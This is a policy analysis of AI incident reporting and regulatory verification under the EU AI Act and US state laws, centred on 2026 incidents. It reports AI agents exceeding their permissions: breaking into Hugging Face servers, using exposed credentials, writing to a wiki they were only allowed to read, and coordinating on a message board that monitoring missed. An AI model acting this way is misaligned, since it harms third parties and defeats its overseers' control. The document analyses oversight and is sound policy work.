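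OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board another team had seen in May. On this account, the delay came from poor internal communication, not from a wish to put off reporting. A regulator would still have to decide whose knowledge counts. If an engineer's knowledge is enough, OpenAI was aware of a problem in May, but if only the responsible managers' knowledge counts, a company with poor internal communication gets more time to report.

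### Whether the law required a report

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, that some dispute whether the AI Act covers such incidents.

Küsters, a digital policy expert at the think tank cep, argues that it probably does not. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Article 55, which contains the duty to report serious incidents, applies to providers of models already on the market. The model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and it was taking an internal test.

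One answer is that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, stresses that this model was a released product, available in Europe, whose provider has to report serious incidents. OpenAI confirms in its report that agents running the model executed code on a Hugging Face server and copied a small amount of private data. But they ran with reduced safeguards in a test that customers could not have set up, so OpenAI could argue that this was still research. The dispute then depends on whether the exemption is based on the model or the activity. If it is based on the model, the reporting duty still applies when a developer tests a model it has already released.

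The exemption does not extend to testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory. This weakens the argument that an accidental escape involving Hugging Face's servers falls outside the exemption.

Even if the Act applied, the company had to report the event only if it was a serious incident. The Act's definition does not list cybersecurity breaches as such, though the code of practice does. A company that signed the code may therefore have promised to report more than the Act requires.

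Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The difference could easily depend on whether a released model is involved. If only the prototype had been involved, Hugging Face could have suffered the same damage, but the case for a duty to report would have been much weaker.

A provider in doubt can report anyway. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, sees this as a way to counter the commercial incentive to read the definition narrowly. Reporting still has the drawback of inviting questions.

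### Incidents that outsiders found

Two other OpenAI incidents suggest that the company did not report every doubtful case. In May 2026 its agents posted about 18,000 messages on a dormant German wiki for software developers, where they had permission to read but not to write. The same month, agents made unplanned use of RubyGems, an online software registry. Outside researchers were the first to tell the public about both incidents.

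| Incident | When it happened | When the EU was told | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Before 21 July, according to an official | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) |
| Anthropic's first three break-ins | Before 30 July | Before 30 July, according to an official | 30 July (Anthropic) |
| German wiki | May | Disputed | 4 September (researchers), 5 September (OpenAI) |
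| RubyGems | May | No formal report by 18 September | 11 September (researchers) |

The wiki incident became public at least 96 days after it began, and the RubyGems incident at least 103 days after. Part of the wiki delay came after detection, since OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks before the company said anything, according to a Reuters finding cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

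News reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the EU. On 7 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, answered questions about the wiki and said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. The Next Web and Hennis both took this to mean a report about the wiki. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) leaves open which incident the report concerned. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face incident but not the wiki.

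Euractiv's version seems more likely. It came later, and its journalist had been in direct contact with the Commission about which OpenAI incidents had led to a formal report. Regnier could easily have been referring to the Hugging Face report when he answered a question about the wiki. The date the Commission received the report would help settle the matter, but the Commission would not disclose it.

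A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had no formal report. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" fairly narrowly, since the company reported only the gravest of the three incidents.

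A narrow reading would be easy to defend in the wiki case, because nobody was hurt, nothing was stolen, and filling up an abandoned website is hardly serious harm to property. But the agents had got around restrictions and passed messages to each other, as they did again before the Hugging Face break-in, so regulators might have wanted to know about the wiki in May.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses a broader definition that includes events that could have caused harm. Hennis counts three places where the code of practice requires developers to consider near misses, for example when they reassess their own safety frameworks. The code does not require them to report near misses to the AI Office.

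A lack of clear internal rules may also have contributed. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no information on any framework at OpenAI for reporting serious incidents. When OpenAI acknowledged the wiki incident on 5 September 2026, it promised to publish such a framework within weeks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Euractiv reported that OpenAI published the framework on 16 September and revealed further cases of models behaving in unintended ways at the same time.

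On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Fortune (2026) covered the disclosure alongside the EU's new enforcement team, which was about to start work. By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet while they were told they were in a simulation. The public accounts of the July disclosure do not give dates for the break-ins or their discovery, so readers cannot tell from them how long Anthropic took to disclose the incidents.

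Outsiders publish the incidents they find, while a company may report an incident to the AI Office and never announce it. Publicly known cases therefore don't establish that AI companies usually fail to find their own incidents.

### The Commission's questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The requests followed the incidents, but the range of recipients shows that the Commission was asking about more than the firms involved.

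Requests about the incidents themselves became public in October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office had decided that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

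*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. The Commission evidently did not trust the reports it had received to give a full count, since it was asking for the number of incidents four months after OpenAI's first notice.

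Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December or January, citing a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. The Commission said only that it was assessing both companies' replies. According to the same sources, the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. It would then avoid the question of whether a report was due, but would still have to address the research exemption, which legal experts had already raised as an objection.

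Other developers will notice that the two companies facing a possible investigation had both told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew, and they might conclude that it is safer to say nothing. But silence would probably not have hidden OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face incident for long, because the victim had already gone public and had found OpenAI's server name in its own records. Silence is more tempting when no victim is likely to notice the incident. The RubyGems case is the better test of whether the Commission will penalise staying silent.

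### Short first reports or one full report

A regulator can ask for a short report within days, followed by updates, or for one full report after the firm has investigated. The EU's code of practice takes the first approach. After the initial report, a provider must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Europe's data protection law also lets a company report a breach of personal data within 72 hours and add details later.

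OpenAI's public statements followed a similar pattern. OpenAI (2026) published a short notice on 21 July, one day after making the connection. A week later it added that the models had also used exposed passwords or keys to enter four accounts on four other services, and that it had never planned to release the prototype. Fortune (2026) observed that this update had seven bullet points, while Hugging Face's account, published alongside it, was 23 pages long. OpenAI published its full report on 26 August.

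A single full report would have taken 37 days after OpenAI made the connection. Under a 15-day limit, it would have been due on 4 August, 22 days before the company finished investigating. OpenAI would have had to file late or call an unfinished investigation complete.

Early notice also helps other people protect themselves. Hugging Face published its first account three days after the break-in ended, without knowing who was responsible. When OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among its evidence on 20 July, Hugging Face could confirm that they matched the ones in its own investigation. OpenAI would probably have called even without the published account, but the account gave it a reason to suspect a connection.

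The drawback is that early accounts can mislead, and the least flattering facts may come last. After OpenAI staff gave a talk about the incident on 5 August, Küsters wrote that monitoring had missed the agents' message board and that only an outage about two months later brought the board to light. Three weeks after the talk, the full report showed that an OpenAI team had seen activity on the board in late May and that a monitoring tool had raised an alert in June. Readers of only the early accounts would have concluded that nobody at OpenAI had seen a warning before July.

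OpenAI may have learned of the May observation only during its review, so this doesn't necessarily mean it held the facts back. But a firm that wanted to hide something could put it in the last report, when fewer people are paying attention. Under the code, a firm also has some control over when that report is due, because the 60 days start only once the incident is resolved.

Staged reports also mean more paperwork. The FDA received about 110,000 device reports a month in the period that Everhart and colleagues studied, so requiring even one update for each would double the number of filings. A single report makes more sense for devices, at least for routine malfunctions. AI developers have far fewer incidents to report. Even with 30 incidents a year and three filings for each, the AI Office would receive fewer than two documents a week.

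For AI incidents, a short first report therefore seems better, as long as later reports have fixed deadlines. The first report should give the dates of the event, the first internal warning and the firm's decision that the event was reportable. A firm that does not yet know one of these dates could write "unknown" and fill it in later. On 21 July OpenAI could in good faith have given 19 July as the date of its first warning, and would then have had to correct it to late May.

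## What a regulator can check, and what a poor filing costs

If, in July 2026, the EU's AI Office had asked OpenAI when the company got its first internal warning, the office would have had to rely on OpenAI's answer, because OpenAI held the logs. Much of an AI safety filing is self-declared in the same way. Chemical dossiers and health-record attestations also start as statements by the filer, but outsiders can check more of them.

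### What outsiders can check

Suppose a REACH dossier reports how toxic a substance is to fish. Under the standard method, a laboratory exposes fish to several concentrations for 96 hours and works out which concentration would kill half of them. Another laboratory can buy the same substance, repeat the test and expect a similar result. Repeating tests is expensive and uses more animals, so ECHA's experts normally review the written dossier instead. Even when a company argues that it doesn't need to run a test, an independent toxicologist can examine the same molecule and the published data on similar ones.

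A doctor's attestation covers a past period that nobody can rerun. But doctors had to keep supporting documents that auditors could ask for. For some claims, there is also evidence elsewhere. For example, if a doctor claims to have sent 40% of prescriptions electronically, pharmacies should have received them.

| Claim | Evidence | Who holds it | Can an outsider repeat the check? |
|---|---|---|---|
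| Toxicity of a chemical | Laboratory study by a standard method | The laboratory and the registrant | Yes, for the price of a new study |
| A doctor's use of certified software | Software reports and other records | The doctor, and sometimes pharmacies | No, but an auditor can inspect the records |
| Computing used to train an AI model | Chip counts, training logs, cloud bills | The developer and any cloud provider | No, but an outsider can make an estimate |
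| Results of AI safety evaluations | Test questions, transcripts, scores | The developer, and sometimes an outside evaluator | Partly, for public tests on released models |
| Security measures | Access settings, logs, results of trial break-ins | The developer | Only with the developer's permission |
| Adherence to a published framework | The framework and records of internal decisions | The public has the framework, the developer has the records | Only where the framework sets a measurable condition |
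| Absence of incidents | Monitoring logs | The developer | No, but one counterexample can disprove it |

Training compute is the easiest of the five AI claims to estimate from outside. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 chips for 150 days, and each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second but achieves 40% of that in practice. The total is 1.04 × 10^26 operations, just above the American threshold. An outsider who knows the chips and the dates but can only guess that the efficiency is between 30% and 50% gets a range from 0.78 to 1.30 × 10^26 and can't tell whether the model is covered. With ten times as many chips, the whole range would be above the threshold.

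The leading developers are probably far enough above the line for such an estimate to show that they are over it. A smaller firm near the line has a reason to report a low number, so the regulator would need its logs or cloud bills. New York also counts the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which is harder to estimate because it may be spread over many short runs.

Evaluation results are partly repeatable. Anyone can run a public test on a released model, but the score depends on the tools the model can use, the instructions it gets and the number of attempts. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the EU's code of practice requires providers to bring out what a model can do in practice, including when it is part of a larger system. If an outsider gets a lower score than the developer reported, the developer may have exaggerated, or the outsider may have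 used a weaker set-up.

The results that matter most for safety are the hardest to repeat. Developers keep many test questions about weapons secret, and they often test models with some safeguards switched off, whereas an outsider using the public version would get refusals. Developers can also update a model without changing its name, so the outsider may not be testing the model that the filing describes. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a public tool that collects test evidence relevant to the EU code. Its makers intend it to help people inspect the evidence and state that it does not certify any provider as compliant.

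Security claims are even harder to check. A developer may claim that only 20 employees can copy a model's weights. An outsider who tried to test this without permission would probably be committing a crime, and if the developer published its defences in detail, it would help thieves. The absence of known thefts doesn't prove the claim, though a successful theft could disprove it. An inspector on the developer's premises could check who has access on the day of the visit.

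How easily a regulator can check whether a developer followed its own framework depends on how the developer worded its promises. If it promised to hold back any model that scores above 50% on a named test, anyone who knows the score and the release date can check. Almost nothing would breach a promise to "consider" appropriate measures. California, New York and Illinois can all fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks, so a vague promise is legally safer than a specific one. New York limits this by requiring the framework to describe the developer's practices "in detail".

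A developer that files no incident reports is in effect claiming that nothing reportable happened. Outsiders can disprove this by finding an incident, as researchers did twice with OpenAI in September 2026, but they can't confirm it. They are also least likely to see incidents inside the company. Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that developers often run more advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products have.

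### How specific the documents are

Several groups have scored the documents that AI developers publish. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI reviewed twelve safety frameworks and found a median score of 18%. They took their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% on one it met to the highest standard. One or two researchers gave the initial scores, and two others reviewed them for consistency.

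The low scores partly reflect a high standard, which the researchers call aspirational. But a company that copied the best practice among its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so the developers could have done much better using practices that already existed.

Several of the gaps make a framework hard to enforce:

- Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.
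- Most reserved discretion over important decisions, such as whether to pause development, with phrases like "as appropriate".
- Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

Stelling and colleagues scored only what the frameworks promise, so a careful company with a short document could score worse than a careless one with a long document. They marked down discretionary wording, which helps explain why their ranking differs from others. They gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, using broader evidence, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

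*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covers a wider range of disclosures. Its team contacted 23 companies. Seven prepared reports about themselves, and the team prepared reports on six more. Companies could respond to their initial scores before the team settled the final ones. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, and the other twelve companies averaged about 36.

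A third study, *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025), gave some developers much better marks. It used several language models to score how complete the public documentation of 50 AI models was, giving the most weight to safety evaluations (25%) and critical risks (20%). xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80%, while most providers were below 60%. In the SaferAI review, the same three companies scored 16%, 18% and 34%.

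The two studies examined different documents, so their scores do not contradict each other. The *Atlas* measured whether information about a model was present, and the SaferAI review measured how firmly a company had committed to managing risk. ECHA's checks showed a similar gap. Nearly all the late 2010 dossiers passed its completeness check, but most of the dossiers selected for its compliance check failed. Checking whether information was present also took less work. Mamirov and colleagues scored all 50 models for less than $3, or about six cents each, while the SaferAI team wrote over 100,000 words to justify its scores for twelve companies.

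Common headings would make the easier kind of check more reliable. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in documentation for five leading models and 100 others, and information on how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. A regulator could standardize the headings with a template, but that wouldn't make the risk thresholds in a filing more precise.

### Documents that came after the model

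xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model and its test results, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. The card is dated 20 August, 42 days after the launch. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. Two well-known cases don't show how common such delays are.

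xAI also changed its commitments. Its draft framework set specific capability thresholds, which it removed from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4's results on tests of hacking ability exceeded the draft thresholds, according to Stelling and colleagues. Anyone with both versions could see what had changed, but someone who read only the final framework could not have found a breach.

New York's law addresses both problems. Developers must publish a transparency report by the day they deploy a new frontier model, and a large developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Outsiders can check these dates easily. However, "deploy" excludes giving others access mainly to develop or evaluate the model, so a developer might call an early release a test. That would be hard to defend if ordinary customers were paying to use it.

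### The open letter

In November 2026 the campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, sent an open letter to EU leaders. As Uuk summarises it, the letter argues that the AI Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' self-declarations. It therefore calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, for instance about computing power and evaluation results. It also urges the Commission to follow its information requests with stronger measures where necessary, from its own evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

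The letter is right that the EU can check little at present, but the main shortage is of people and expertise. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them. The unit with these powers had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Office sent its first information requests to more than 30 companies, so it had about one person for each company, even if the staff had no other work.

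The EU says its AI law is strong enough because companies must assess and reduce risks or face large fines or even bans, according to Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026). But a fine deters false claims only if someone is likely to detect them. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the 3% maximum is €300 million. If the chance of detection is 2%, the expected fine is €6 million, which may be less than the cost of delaying a model. Better verification would raise the expected fine without changing the law.

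The AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, and expects to use its formal powers where these discussions fall short, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Discussions can be a good way to learn how a developer tests its models, but they are less useful for detecting omissions, since the developer helps decide what they cover.

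The EU relies on self-declarations for high-risk systems too. A provider that decides its system poses no significant risk must still register it. In April 2026 EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objected in *Safeguard the AI Act* that the Parliament and the Council both wanted to leave the reason for the exemption out of the database. Without the reason, a reader could see that a provider had exempted itself but not whether it had a plausible case.

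### Auditors, employees and researchers

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audits as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. According to Crowell & Moring, the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor describes whether the developer has complied and makes recommendations (DLA Piper, 2026).

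An auditor can check things that outsiders can't. Under the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text, the version the Senate passed, the auditor can see unredacted documents and any other material it reasonably needs. The developer can require the auditor to read this material on the premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. With this access, an auditor could compare the claim that 20 people can copy the weights with the actual access settings. The auditor's payment may not depend on the result of the audit.

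The audits still have three weaknesses. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, which may want to be hired again next year. The auditor checks the developer against its own framework, so a developer with a vague framework could easily pass. And the required audit covers the law's section on frameworks and transparency, but the duty to report incidents is in a separate section. An auditor would check whether the developer followed its own procedure for identifying incidents, but would not necessarily search the logs for incidents the developer had failed to report.

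Employees are more likely to notice those. Illinois gives them confidential channels for raising safety concerns and protects them from retaliation, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. These channels are the best available check on a claim of no incidents, because staff may know about one that left no trace outside the company. But they have to realise that what they saw matters. The OpenAI team that saw the agents' message board in May 2026 might have had no reason to contact a regulator, since the Hugging Face break-in had not yet happened.

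New York's law does not provide for audits, but the new research centre at Binghamton University could give DIGIT technical help. The centre could rerun public tests, estimate training compute and compare successive versions of a framework. The law's reporting and transparency sections give DIGIT documents to review but no right to test an unreleased model. The centre would need a developer's cooperation to test one, whereas the EU's AI Office can request access.

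### The case for confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to keep some information from the public. An account of how a model escaped its test environment could help someone repeat the attack, and a competitor could learn from details of how a model works. New York lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could therefore compare the two versions later.

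Incident reports get more protection. Under the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act, they and the summaries of risks from internal use of models are exempt from the state's public-records law. From 2028, DIGIT must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. DIGIT will find it hard to make the report both informative and anonymous, because with perhaps ten large developers, readers could often guess which company a detailed description referred to.

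Keeping incident reports confidential makes them harder for outsiders to check, but it may lead developers to file more of them. Suppose public news of an incident would cost a developer $50 million in lost business and lawsuits, while a confidential report would cost $5 million in repairs and follow-up questions. The fine for not reporting is $1 million. If the developer stays silent and someone exposes the incident, it loses $51 million.

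| If reports are | Cost of reporting | Silence is cheaper if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|---|
| Public | $50 million | 98% |
| Confidential | $5 million | 10% |

The numbers are invented, and they leave out the extra damage to a company's reputation if it tried to hide an incident. But as long as publicity costs far more than the fine, a company has much more reason to report in confidence. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) similarly argues that developers may rationally accept a small penalty for not disclosing their training data if disclosure would expose them to larger copyright or privacy claims. The Californian law it examines caps penalties at $2,500 per violation.

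*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) is more optimistic. It accepts that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if nobody can check its reports, but expects the incentive to mislead to be weak, because developers must publish frameworks and this written record would help regulators if a claim later turned out to be false. That seems reasonable for claims that events are likely to test, but it is less convincing for incidents that may never come to light, since a false record endangers a company only if someone finds contrary evidence.

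Regulators could also widen scrutiny without publishing anything. DIGIT can already share incident reports with other government bodies, and the shared reports stay exempt from New York's public-records law. Narayan proposes that states share them through an existing platform for financial regulators, which would let officials in several states compare what a developer told each of them.

### What a late or thin filing costs

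A late filing does more harm when the product has a short life. If a chemical stays on the market for 30 years, a dossier filed 30 days late is missing for 0.3% of the time people are exposed. If a company replaces an AI model after six months, a safety report that is 30 days late is missing for a sixth of the model's life, including the start, when users know least about the model. Grok 4's 42-day delay would be nearly a quarter of six months.

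The harm from a late filing depends just as much on the type of filing. Registering a developer's address and owners a month late is unlikely to harm anyone, especially when the regulator already knows who the developer is. If a developer reports a break-in a month late, other companies may leave the same flaw open or keep using passwords that have been stolen. The harm from a late risk summary falls somewhere in between, depending on whether anyone would have acted on it.

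Thin filings can do more damage than late ones, because nobody sends a reminder once a document has arrived. Under REACH, a missing toxicity study can leave workers exposed for years to a hazard the study would have revealed, and the harm tends to grow with the amount used. In the health-record scheme, the damage was mostly financial, and Medicare could in principle recover the money. With AI, a thin filing may do no harm for months, until a weakness it left out leads to a serious incident. Some possible harms, such as those from a biological weapon made with an AI's help, would be irreversible.

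An AI model that runs only on its developer's servers is easier to withdraw than a chemical. The developer can switch it off within minutes, though customers who depend on it may suffer. A chemical company can quickly stop selling a substance but can't remove what has already reached the soil or water. Similarly, a developer can't recall model weights that others have downloaded, so a regulator would need to find a serious fault in the filing before the weights are released. Withdrawal from the market has no effect on a model that the developer uses only internally.

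AI filings go out of date much faster than chemical ones. A molecule's toxicity doesn't change, so a good test remains useful for decades, even if the quantities and uses in the dossier need updating. AI test results apply to one version of a model in one set-up. If a developer releases a new leading model every four months, a yearly audit covers three models, and the report may describe two that customers no longer use. Reviews of frameworks also age quickly. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues published scores for Anthropic's May 2025 framework, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

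Auditors can reduce this problem by focusing on the company's procedures. Its rules for who can copy weights, who can stop a release and who reviews alarms are likely to outlast any single model. The Illinois text requires auditors to assess internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework. Such an audit could stay useful for a year, although it wouldn't show whether the newest model is dangerous.

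### Few firms, but weak evidence

ECHA's experts check only a small share of dossiers, but New York can afford to examine every filing because there are only about ten large developers and they bear the cost. If DIGIT spent $10 million a year, split equally among ten developers, each would pay $1 million, or 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. High stakes would justify spending at least that much, and money shouldn't be the main obstacle to close scrutiny. Finding enough experts who don't already work for the developers may be harder.

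Random checks would also be effective against general carelessness. Suppose a developer files 200 evaluation results, 20 of which are wrong. A regulator that reruns 20 results at random has an 89% chance of including at least one wrong result. But if the developer has misstated only one result, the chance falls to 10%. The regulator should therefore deliberately select results on the most dangerous capabilities and check the rest at random.

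Without such checks, a developer could meet every deadline in New York and still tell the state little that it can rely on. Because dates are easy to verify, regulators may be tempted to judge developers by punctuality, which would encourage them to file a thin document on time when a better one would take another month. New York's law in principle lets the state penalize a thin document filed on time, since the penalty of up to $1 million applies when a large developer fails to publish or send a "compliant" document, not only when it sends nothing. But the attorney general would have to show what a compliant document should have contained, which will be difficult until DIGIT or a court has decided how much detail is enough.

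Filing on time has some value even when nobody can check the contents immediately, because it records what a developer claimed on a given date. New York prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If a theft or an employee's report later contradicts the claim, the state can use the filing as evidence in an enforcement action. This works reasonably well when a minor breach exposes a false statement about security, but it is poor protection against a catastrophe, because the evidence might not appear until the harm occurs.
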